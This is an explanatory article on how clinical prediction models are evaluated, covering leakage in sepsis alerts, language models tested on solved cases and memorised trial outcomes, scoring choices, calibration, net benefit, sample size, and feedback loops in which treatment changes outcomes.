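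| Predictions that counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row is nearly meaningless as a test of early warning because it includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis. The second row is the usual way to test a sepsis model. The third row is the relevant one for a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis, and there the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

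Part of the fall comes from losing information about what clinicians did, and part comes from having less data overall when predicting earlier. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders in the record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. The difference between the two drops roughly indicates how much the Epic model relied on what clinicians did.

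The scoring method may also explain part of the fall. Each stay's score was its highest before the cut-off, and a longer stay gives more chances for a high score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. This difference would lower both models' AUROCs and could be why the Epic model's ended up slightly below 0.5. The results also come from one medical center and one version of the model, and the second Epic model's AUROC fell far less under a similar restriction.

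An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and reported that it improved patient outcomes. That doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because an alert that arrives after a doctor first suspects the condition could still speed up the rest of the treatment, but showing this takes a different kind of study.

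The first order only approximates the moment of recognition. Yang, Jiao and colleagues note that it may come too early if it was routine screening, or too late if a worried doctor waited before ordering anything. Removing orders from the model's inputs doesn't remove every sign of suspicion, because a worried nurse may also take the patient's blood pressure more often. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation before the analysis and repeating the test with other plausible ones. The time when a patient meets formal criteria is a poor substitute. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, reading descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases, chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 time. An alert five hours before the Sepsis-3 time would therefore come two hours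 after the clinicians' average starting time.

### Finished cases given to language models

Researchers often test language models on written case summaries, which have a similar problem because someone has already asked the right questions and ordered the right tests, and the answers are in the text.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) describes a 22-year-old man with two days of pain and swelling in his ring finger. He has "jersey finger", a torn tendon. The complete case mentions that he injured the finger pulling on a jersey and that he can't bend the fingertip. A language model started with only the pain and swelling and had to ask for everything else. It never obtained either fact. It learned that the finger was tender and that an X-ray showed swelling, and concluded that he had an infected joint. When it received the two missing facts, it made the right diagnosis.

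Ling tested ten general-purpose language models in these two conditions. The models were right 91.0% of the time with the complete case and 74.2% of the time when they had to gather the evidence themselves over at least six turns. In a third condition, they saw the complete case, picked out the most useful facts and diagnosed from those, and they were right 86.5% of the time. So most of the loss came from not finding the important facts, rather than from not understanding them.

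The exact figures need some caution because Ling describes the comparison as an exploratory screen. It covers 798 model-case pairs, with only 63 to 92 eligible cases per model. The 91.0% is also much higher than language models would score on an unselected set of such cases. In a stricter test that Ling prepared later, a model that saw the complete case was right in only 190 of 320 cases.

The stricter test used 181 of those 190 cases, all of which the model could solve with full information. After three requests for evidence, the model was right in 33.1% of them. When given the three most useful facts from the finished case, which it had picked without knowing the diagnosis, it was right in 73.5%. With six requests or six facts, the figures were 42.0% and 75.7%.

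Some of that gap is due to the simulation. Instead of a real patient, a program answered each request by matching its words to a fact in the case. About 41% of requests produced nothing new, and one request for a blood count returned a blood pressure reading. But Ling also compared equal numbers of facts. The first three requests yielded 2.09 new facts on average, and the model was right in 33.1% of cases with those facts and in 63.0% with the same number picked from the finished case. Choosing facts with hindsight therefore improved accuracy considerably in this setting, although a better questioner or simulator could narrow the gap.

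Chen and colleagues used a language model to split the free text of real hospital stays into separate events, each with a word-for-word quotation and the day on which staff could have known it. Seven AI systems then recommended tests and treatments day by day, without seeing the clinicians' own assessments, plans or diagnoses. Among the runs that ended with an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier recommendation with moderate or severe potential for harm. The graders were told to consider only the evidence available on the day, but they knew each patient's final diagnosis, which makes an earlier omission easier to spot and perhaps to judge too harshly.

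Even a careful replay contains only the tests that the patient's doctors chose to order. If a system recommends a scan the patient never had, there is no result to give it. The Boston emergency study had the same limit, because its models were given only what the staff had chosen to ask and measure.

### Memorised cases and outcomes

The answer may also have been in a language model's training data, since journals publish solved cases and many websites discuss them. The standard check is to compare the model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If accuracy is much lower on the later cases, the model may have memorized the earlier ones.

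Fezzi's audit of cancer trials shows that language models can still recognise a case after its names are removed. The audit covers trials rather than patients, but trial outcomes are public and dated, which makes it easier to study what models remember. Fezzi first removed the title, registration number and enrolment from 675 trials and asked four language models to identify them. Depending on the model, they returned the exact eight-digit registration number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Nobody can guess that number from a trial's design, so the models must have remembered it.

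The models predicted completion much better without enrolment data for these trials than for 136 others whose status became final after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff date.

| Model | AUROC, 675 earlier trials | AUROC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

Memory may not explain the whole fall, because the later trials may simply be harder to predict, and a comparison of dates can't separate the two explanations. Fezzi therefore compared models with different training cutoffs. Claude's is June 2026, so its training data could have included the outcomes of 93 later trials that GPT-5.5's could not. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should be largest on those 93 trials. It was 0.01 there and 0.24 on the 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could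 have been trained on. Fezzi concludes that memory doesn't explain the differences between the models. That is reasonable but far from certain, since only 9 of the 43 trials had stopped early. The comparison also doesn't show how much each model relied on memory for the earlier trials.

When building a test set of cases new to a model, the date that matters is when each outcome could first have become public, rather than when the results were published. Fezzi found 137 trials with results published from 2025 onwards, but all of them had finished collecting their main data before Claude's cutoff, and Claude could name 66% of them. Even the 136 later trials were not entirely clean, because 27 had finished collecting their main data before 2024 and the register was slow to update their status. The same problem could arise with a patient whose case appears in a journal this year but whose doctors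 presented it at a conference two years ago. Unpublished hospital records largely avoid it.

### Signs of leakage in a paper

Readers usually can't inspect the data, but a paper often contains enough to raise or settle doubts. The first thing to look for is a stated index time and an explanation of when each kind of input became available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that every paper include a short statement of this. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* treats a clearly declared and enforced starting point as a consistent mark of a good study. If a paper doesn't give this information, its results may still be sound, but the reader can't tell.

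Warning signs in a model's list of inputs include diagnosis codes from the same stay, the length of the stay, where the patient went after discharge, and any total that covers the whole stay. Rankings of the most important inputs can be even more revealing. If a mortality model depends heavily on palliative care or a do-not-resuscitate order, its predictions at best reflect a decision that staff had already made.

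Leakage can also show up when a model relies heavily on an input that makes no medical sense. One of the codes-only models gave considerable weight to the code for a superficial injury of the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians are more likely to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code was a sign that the patient would live.

A very high AUROC is a reason to check further, particularly if much richer models have done worse on the same data, though some outcomes are easy to predict. For a model that claims to give early warning, the reader should look for results from before clinicians' first orders, and for a version without inputs such as antibiotics. A paper that reports only predictions up to the moment of diagnosis has not tested the claim.

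Evaluating a language model requires knowing who wrote the case text and when, and whether any of the outcomes became public only after the training cutoff. Similar accuracy on old and new cases is reassuring only if some of the new cases come after the cutoff. Shared code and data also help, because researchers can miss leakage even when they are looking for it. One team discovered only in a second audit that it had mistakenly given its model the length of each intensive care stay.

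## Scoring predictions against what happened

Even with fair predictions and an outcome for every patient, the same model can look good or poor depending on how researchers score it. In 2021, for example, when hundreds of US hospitals were using the first Epic Sepsis Model, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight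 patients to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues is the largest test so far of the second version. At each of the four health systems, they set the alert threshold at the score that flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis. Fixing sensitivity makes the other figures easier to compare.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
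|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity per stay | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Median lead over the Sepsis-3 time | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
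| Median lead over clinicians' first order | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Sepsis cases left out by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

### Why most alerts are false

At Michigan, the model's specificity was 83%, but only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Out of 1,000 stays there, about 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 25. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or 163. So 25 of the 188 flagged patients have sepsis.

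If the same model ran on a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, it would flag 120 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 136 of the 800 without, for a PPV of 47% (120 of 256). PPV depends on how common sepsis is, so a PPV measured in an intensive care unit is a poor guide to the PPV in an emergency department.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new place, and they often don't. In the Mass General Brigham test by Dutta and colleagues, the sensitivity and specificity for all visits would give a PPV of about 32% among patients admitted from the emergency department, but it was actually 19.5%. Among patients sick enough to be admitted, it is harder to tell who has the condition and who doesn't, and the researchers also used a different threshold for them.

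A model can have a higher PPV at a hospital where sepsis is less common if its specificity is higher there. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, but its PPV was higher because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 17% at Michigan.

### Scoring per stay or per prediction

The Epic model gives a new score every 15 minutes, so Michigan patients had a median of 93 scores each. Evaluating the model per stay gives one result per stay, based on whether any score before the onset of sepsis reached the threshold. Evaluating it per prediction treats each score as a separate forecast and checks whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as four hours.

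The second method lowers the AUROC from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.86 and the PPV from 13–26% to 2–4%. Most of the fall in PPV comes from requiring that sepsis develop within four hours of the alert. If a patient's score passes the threshold at noon and she develops sepsis at 8 p.m., the noon alert counts as correct when scored per stay but false when scored at four hours. Depending on the hospital, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. When Wong and colleagues counted sepsis at any later point in the stay, that number dropped to between 4 and 8, but the AUROC fell further, to 0.72–0.83, because events further ahead are harder to predict.

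Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals where the second Epic model was running silently. For the per-stay method, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. For the other method, they took the highest score of the previous two hours at every hour from the second hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

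They argue that per-stay scoring is biased. It ignores any false alarm that a sepsis patient set off more than eight hours before onset. It also gives patients without sepsis few chances to set off a false alarm, because half of them left within 4.7 hours. The second bias depends on which patients a study includes. It probably ran the other way in the study by Kamran and colleagues, which covered only admitted patients, because those without sepsis had more time to reach a high score.

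An AUROC of 0.62 is also well below the per-prediction figures at the four health systems. One likely reason is that those hospitals had each tuned the model on their own past patients, while the Boston hospitals used the general version. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so ranking new arrivals above patients who have been in hospital for days raises a single AUROC over all scores, but not an average of hourly ones.

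Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced the later alerts nearest to the onset of sepsis. The scoring method partly explains the drop. If an alert must come within eight hours of onset to count as correct, one that comes ten hours before is scored as false, even though it may have led a nurse to check the patient and watch her more closely.

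Whether to score per stay or per prediction depends on how staff respond to an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay, scoring per stay is close to how the hospital uses the model. If every alert interrupts someone, the per-prediction PPV matches what staff experience.

### How early the alerts come

Lead time is usually reported as a median over the correct alerts. This median is easy to misread because it excludes false alarms and patients the model missed. For example, a model that flagged every patient on arrival would have the longest possible lead time, despite its false alarms.

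Lead time also depends on when patients fall ill. At Emory, 71.5% of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and half of the patients met the criteria within 3.7 hours of arrival, so the median lead time of 1.9 hours could hardly have been much longer. In Oregon the median was 10.3 hours, and a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours early. Alerts that early may have little to do with the infection that eventually developed.

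Whether these lead times are useful depends on what clinicians already knew. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed when clinicians would start antibiotics, and by its 7.0-hour figure, the typical correct alert at Emory or MetroHealth came hours too late.

Wong and colleagues therefore also measured how far the alerts came ahead of the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The median lead fell from 10.3 to 3.4 hours in Oregon, where a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than that order. It barely changed at Michigan. When they counted only scores from before the first order, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, much less than the 0.15 drop that Kamran and colleagues found for the first version. On this evidence, the second version depends far less on what clinicians have already done.

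All four hospitals were already showing the second version's alerts to staff, so an alert may have prompted the order that the researchers counted as the clinicians' own recognition. Some of the lead over clinicians may therefore be the time they took to respond to an alert.

The rule that ignores first-hour scores without a blood count left some patients with no usable prediction. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only 54% of the sepsis cases at Emory, 51% in Oregon and 48% at MetroHealth, compared with 42% at Michigan. Doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without the model, since they arrived very ill. But part of the difference between hospitals comes from how quickly each one runs blood counts, and a hospital with a slow laboratory should expect the model to perform worse than its headline figure.

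### Whether the probabilities are right

None of the measures so far depends on whether the outcome occurs in 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30%. The Epic score is not a percentage, though it looks like one, and a score of 14 at Michigan serves the same purpose as a 37 at Emory.

For a model that gives probabilities, the simplest check is the ratio of observed to expected outcomes. The expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the ratio was 1.23.

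An average can hide errors that cancel out. If a model predicts 10% for one group of patients and 30% for another group of the same size, and 20% of each group have the outcome, the ratio is 1.0 even though the predictions don't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too spread out. The ideal slope is 1, and below that the high predictions tend to be too high and the low ones too low, which often happens when a model has fitted the quirks of its training data. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so its main problem was the level of its probabilities rather than their spread.

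The fullest check is a calibration plot. Researchers sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into perhaps ten equal groups, and plot each group's average prediction against the share who had the outcome. The points of a well-calibrated model lie along the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues prefer such a plot, with confidence intervals, to any single number, because a model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others. They advise against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which can miss serious errors in a small study and flag trivial ones in a very large study.

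Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Adjusting the level and spread of the ADNEX probabilities to fit the new patients moved the calibration plot closer to the diagonal. The AUROC stayed the same because the order of the patients had not changed. But the corrected probabilities were higher, so more women passed the 10% threshold, and the share classified correctly fell. The model caught more cancers but also wrongly flagged more benign tumours. Surgeons would consider a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, but simple accuracy counts them equally.

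### Whether the predictions lead to better decisions

Net benefit gives the two errors different weights. The weight comes from the decision threshold *t*, the risk at which a doctor and patient would choose to act. Acting at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so an unnecessary operation counts one-ninth as much as a cancer treated properly. For *n* patients, of whom TP are correctly flagged and FP wrongly flagged:

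Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX has a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44. This figure is useful mainly in comparison with the alternatives. Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of zero, and giving it to all 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, has one of 434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9), or 0.43.

The model's advantage over operating on everyone looks tiny, but it is easier to judge as a number of operations. The model spares 296 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery and misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the misses offset 180 of the spared operations. That leaves a net gain of 116 unnecessary operations avoided among 894 women, or about 13 per 100. This gain is worth having, but it is smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest because nearly half of these women had cancer,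 so operating on all of them was already a reasonable policy.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients differ in how they weigh the errors. The range should come from medical judgement about the decision. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries put the sensible range at 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than both simple policies throughout it. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally harmful. They also say that no AUROC, however high, is enough by itself to make a model useful.

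The formula can also be applied to the Michigan sepsis alerts, although the researchers there did not do so. Per 1,000 stays, the model gives 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones.

| | Quick check by a nurse (worth doing at 5% risk) | Antibiotics (worth giving at 20% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts that outweigh one correct alert | 19 | 4 |
| Net correct alerts per 1,000 stays, using the model | 16 | −16 |
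| Same, acting on every patient | −9 | −199 |
| Same, acting on nobody | 0 | 0 |

The two thresholds are invented, but in general, alerts do better than no alerts only if their PPV is higher than *t*. Michigan's PPV of 13% is high enough for the nurse's check but not for antibiotics.

Net benefit is calculated from records, on the assumption that clinicians act on every alert and that acting helps as much as the chosen threshold implies. A model with no net benefit on past patients is unlikely to help new ones, but a model with a good net benefit might not help them either.

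### How many patients are enough

All of these figures are estimates, and in a small study they can be badly off. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether patients admitted with Covid-19 will get worse. Each study had 100 patients, and the model was perfectly calibrated by design. Even so, where the model predicted a risk under 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% between studies. A researcher who ran only one of these studies could easily have concluded that the model was dangerous.

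A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley and colleagues instead recommend calculating the sample size for each study. Researchers specify their assumptions, including how common the outcome will be and how the predictions will be distributed, and the precision they need for each measure. The minimum sample size is the largest number required for any measure. For the Covid-19 model, with an outcome in 43% of patients, the required number was 347 for the AUROC, 423 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 949 for the calibration slope. A study large enough to estimate the AUROC precisely can therefore be much too small to check calibration.

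Studies of rare outcomes need far more patients. At Michigan's sepsis rate, finding 200 cases takes nearly 4,900 stays. Even a large study can have too few cases in a subgroup to estimate performance precisely. The Boston study had 1,049 sepsis cases, but only 54 were in patients under 34. The model detected 35% of those 54, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.

Testing a model on more patients from one hospital doesn't show how well it will do at another. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. That interval applies only to the average, and a comparable model in a new setting would likely score between 0.660 and 0.983, which is anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect. Nine of the studies also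 used the same public database, MIMIC-III, so the 34 results are not fully independent.

### Patients who leave or die first

Some patients leave the hospital before the outcome can be observed. Half of the visits to MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so a prediction about the next 12 hours often extended past the patient's departure. Counting such patients as free of sepsis is reasonable if those who get worse come back to the same hospital. If the model flags a patient who then develops sepsis and goes to another hospital, the correct prediction is counted as a false alarm.

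Over longer periods, whether a model looks calibrated can depend on how the analysis handles patients lost to follow-up. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 19% risk of a stroke within a year. In the first six months, 100 have a stroke. Then 400 of the others move away, and 50 of the remaining 500 have a stroke in the second six months.

- If the researchers count those who moved as stroke-free, the observed risk is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%, and the model seems to overestimate.
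- If they drop them, it is 150 out of 600, or 25%, and the model seems to underestimate.
- If they count people only for as long as they could observe them, the risk is 10% in each half of the year, or 19% overall (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and the model is exactly right.

The third method, Kaplan-Meier estimation, is the usual choice. It assumes that people who left had the same risk as those who stayed, which nobody can check from the data. People who move in with their children because their health is failing would violate this assumption.

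If the 400 had died of other causes instead of moving, the right answer would be 15%. Death would be a competing event, because a dead person can't have a stroke, and the 1,000 people would have only 150 strokes that year. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 19% would then describe the risk if nobody died of anything else. Competing deaths matter little for sepsis alerts, because only about 0.4% of the patients without sepsis in the four-system study died in hospital. They matter a great deal in predictions about older people over ten or twenty years.

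### Scoring a whole predicted future

The model Delphi-2M predicts over such long periods. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built it by adapting GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It uses a person's diagnoses and their age at each one in place of words, along with sex, weight, smoking and drinking. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that follows the health of about 500,000 volunteers.

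From a person's history, the model estimates a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diagnoses and for death. To simulate a future, the program draws a random waiting time for each of these events, and the one with the shortest wait happens next. If *λ* is the rate of an event, the chance that event *j* comes first is:

P(j) = λ_j / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_n)

The program adds that event to the history, updates the rates and draws the next event. The sum includes death, so the model treats it as a competing event.

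The researchers tested the simulations on about 63,600 people whose records they had kept out of the training data. They gave the model each person's history up to age 60, simulated one future per person, and compared that future with what had happened. Across the whole group, the simulated rates of each disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the observed rates. The simulations also reproduced the differences between smokers and non-smokers, and between heavier and lighter people.

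Predictions for individuals were much weaker. In the first simulated year, 17% of the diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for a simulation that used only age and sex. After 20 years the figure was below 14%. A program that assigned diagnoses at random, in the right proportions for each age and sex, would also match the group's disease rates fairly well, but it would not be useful for advising a patient. Delphi-2M's simulated futures are better suited to estimating how much illness a population will have than to predicting which diseases a particular person will get.

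This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because it included only people with a diagnosis both before and after 60, and nobody could have known at 60 who would have one later. It left out people who stayed well, so it can't show how often the model predicts illnesses that they never develop.

The researchers also scored each disease separately by AUROC. For the next diagnosis, the average was 0.76 when they compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model could not score well just by predicting more illness in older people. But a next diagnosis may come only weeks after the previous one and merely refine it. In a stricter test, they gave the model records up to July 2020, ignored the following year, and scored its predictions on diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022. The average AUROC was 0.69. The training data had included earlier records from most of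 these people.

For the Danish test, the researchers ran the unchanged model on new people, using the national health registers of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. They gave it records up to the start of 2016 and scored its predictions against diagnoses made in 2017. The average AUROC was 0.67, even though the registers had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. The diseases that were easier to predict in Britain were mostly easier in Denmark too.

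The way people entered UK Biobank affects the predicted rates more than the ranking, so it can matter even though the drop is small. Most volunteers joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join. The data therefore contain no deaths before recruitment, and the model's death rates for those ages are lower than the national statistics. They do match the rates in UK Biobank itself, because the people used for testing joined in the same way, so checking calibration on held-out volunteers can't reveal the error. An AUROC can't reveal it either, since it depends only on the order of the patients.

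Recruitment also created a false pattern. Staff recorded smoking, drinking and weight when a volunteer joined, which is also when deaths start to appear in the data, so a model could learn that having one's weight recorded raises the risk of dying. To prevent this, the researchers randomly shifted the dates of these entries to between 20 years earlier and 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking and weight that the model could learn.

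Gaps in the records had a similar effect. UK Biobank combines hospital, family doctor and other records, but not every source is available for every volunteer. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Some of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some only reflects whose hospital records the project had. When the test data have the same gaps, learning them improves the model's score.

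## When treatment changes the predicted outcome

The scores in the previous section compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. If the model predicts a future event, the outcome depends partly on how doctors treated her after the index time. The record shows the outcome under the care she received, but nobody observes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under different care.

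According to *From algorithms to action*, a validation study gives a reliable estimate of a model's accuracy as long as the treatment policy doesn't change. But hospitals usually install a model to change treatment, so the estimate may not hold once the model is in use.

### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, the flagged patients have a 50% risk of a bad outcome and the other 900 have a 5% risk, and the model predicts both risks exactly. Doctors then treat the flagged patients, which cuts their risk to 10%.

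| | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the outcome | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients with the outcome | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| PPV | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Observed ÷ expected outcomes | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Forty fewer patients had the outcome, and every measure of the model's performance got worse. If the treatment had cut the risk to 5%, the AUROC would have been exactly 0.5, the same as random guessing.

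*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give her fluids and hydrocortisone, and if her blood pressure holds, the warning counts as a false alarm. In the four-system test of the second Epic Sepsis Model, staff could see the alerts, so some alerts scored as false may have led to antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis. How many did so can't be determined from the records.

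After a hospital starts using a model, treatment that prevents the predicted outcomes makes the model appear to become less accurate. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) state as a general rule that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose an effective tool.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they nearly always do and the measured accuracy falls, a plausible explanation is that acting on the predictions prevented some of the predicted outcomes. Outcomes among unflagged patients can support this explanation. In the example, their risk is still 5%, as predicted, whereas a change in the hospital's patients or laboratory equipment would probably make the predictions less accurate for both groups. Neither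 piece of evidence is proof, because the same pattern would appear if doctors gave high-risk patients a new drug for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Wrong warnings that look correct

Doctors sometimes respond to a bad prognosis by giving less treatment, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model predicts that 100 comatose patients will die, but 20 of them would recover with continued care. If doctors continue treatment, 80 die and the model's positive predictive value (PPV) is 80%. If they withdraw it, all 100 die and the PPV is 100%. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

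Much of the research on this problem concerns cardiac arrest. Doctors can often restart a patient's heart, but the lack of oxygen may have damaged the brain, and many patients stay in a coma. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, the most common cause of death at this stage is withdrawal of life support because doctors expect a poor neurological outcome. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes an imagined 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family reasonably decide to let him die, after which nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

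Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to estimate what would have happened. They studied 2,391 patients who were unconscious after resuscitation and were treated at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 became brain dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died before anyone could tell whether they would wake. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included these 564 because staff may have limited their care in ways the record doesn't show.

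Thirty-eight specialists met by video in groups of three or four to review the 1,431 deaths, using the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each specialist separately estimated the chance that each patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%.

| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients |
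|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 (36%) |
| Some below 1%, others 1% or more | 686 (48%) |
| All 1% or more | 227 (16%) |

In 913 cases (64%), then, at least one expert estimated a chance of 1% or more. This is a very low threshold, which the researchers chose because clinicians in an earlier survey had considered it relevant to their decisions. With a threshold of 10%, the number falls to 203 cases (14%), and all the experts agreed in only 18 of those. The median estimate was between 0 and 1%. The 64% is not an error rate for decisions to withdraw life support, because it is a share of all 1,431 deaths, including the 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

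When the experts reviewed 34 of the cases again at least a year later, their median answer didn't change. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the experts typically rated them "more likely than not" to wake and survive. So the experts can recognise patients who are going to recover. But this doesn't show that one in a hundred of the patients they rate at 1% would recover, and decisions about withdrawing treatment depend on estimates in that range. The experts also knew that the other patients had died, and they had developed their judgement without ever learning how such patients would have done if treatment had continued.

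The timing of the withdrawals gives some reason for concern. A quarter of those made for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, when most of the patients who would recover were still unconscious. The patients who recovered took a median of 47 hours to wake, and a quarter of them took more than 91 hours.

Some evidence also suggests that careful prognosis is rarely wrong. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually waits at least seven days before deciding whether to withdraw life support. Some patients there stayed on life support despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery. This supports that hospital's procedure, but gives less support to decisions made within 37 hours. Studies from countries where doctors don't withdraw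 life support also reduce the problem, although Elmer and colleagues note that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect a poor outcome.

### Scoring models when the outcome is unknowable

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the experts' estimates to test prediction models on 2,497 patients from the same hospital's registry. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered. For the other 1,429, the researchers averaged the estimates of the three to five experts who had reviewed each case. The models received nine early facts about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain.

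They scored the two groups separately. For patients with known outcomes, they used the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. For the other patients, they measured the average gap between the model's probability and the experts'.

| Neural network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
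|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately adjusted towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
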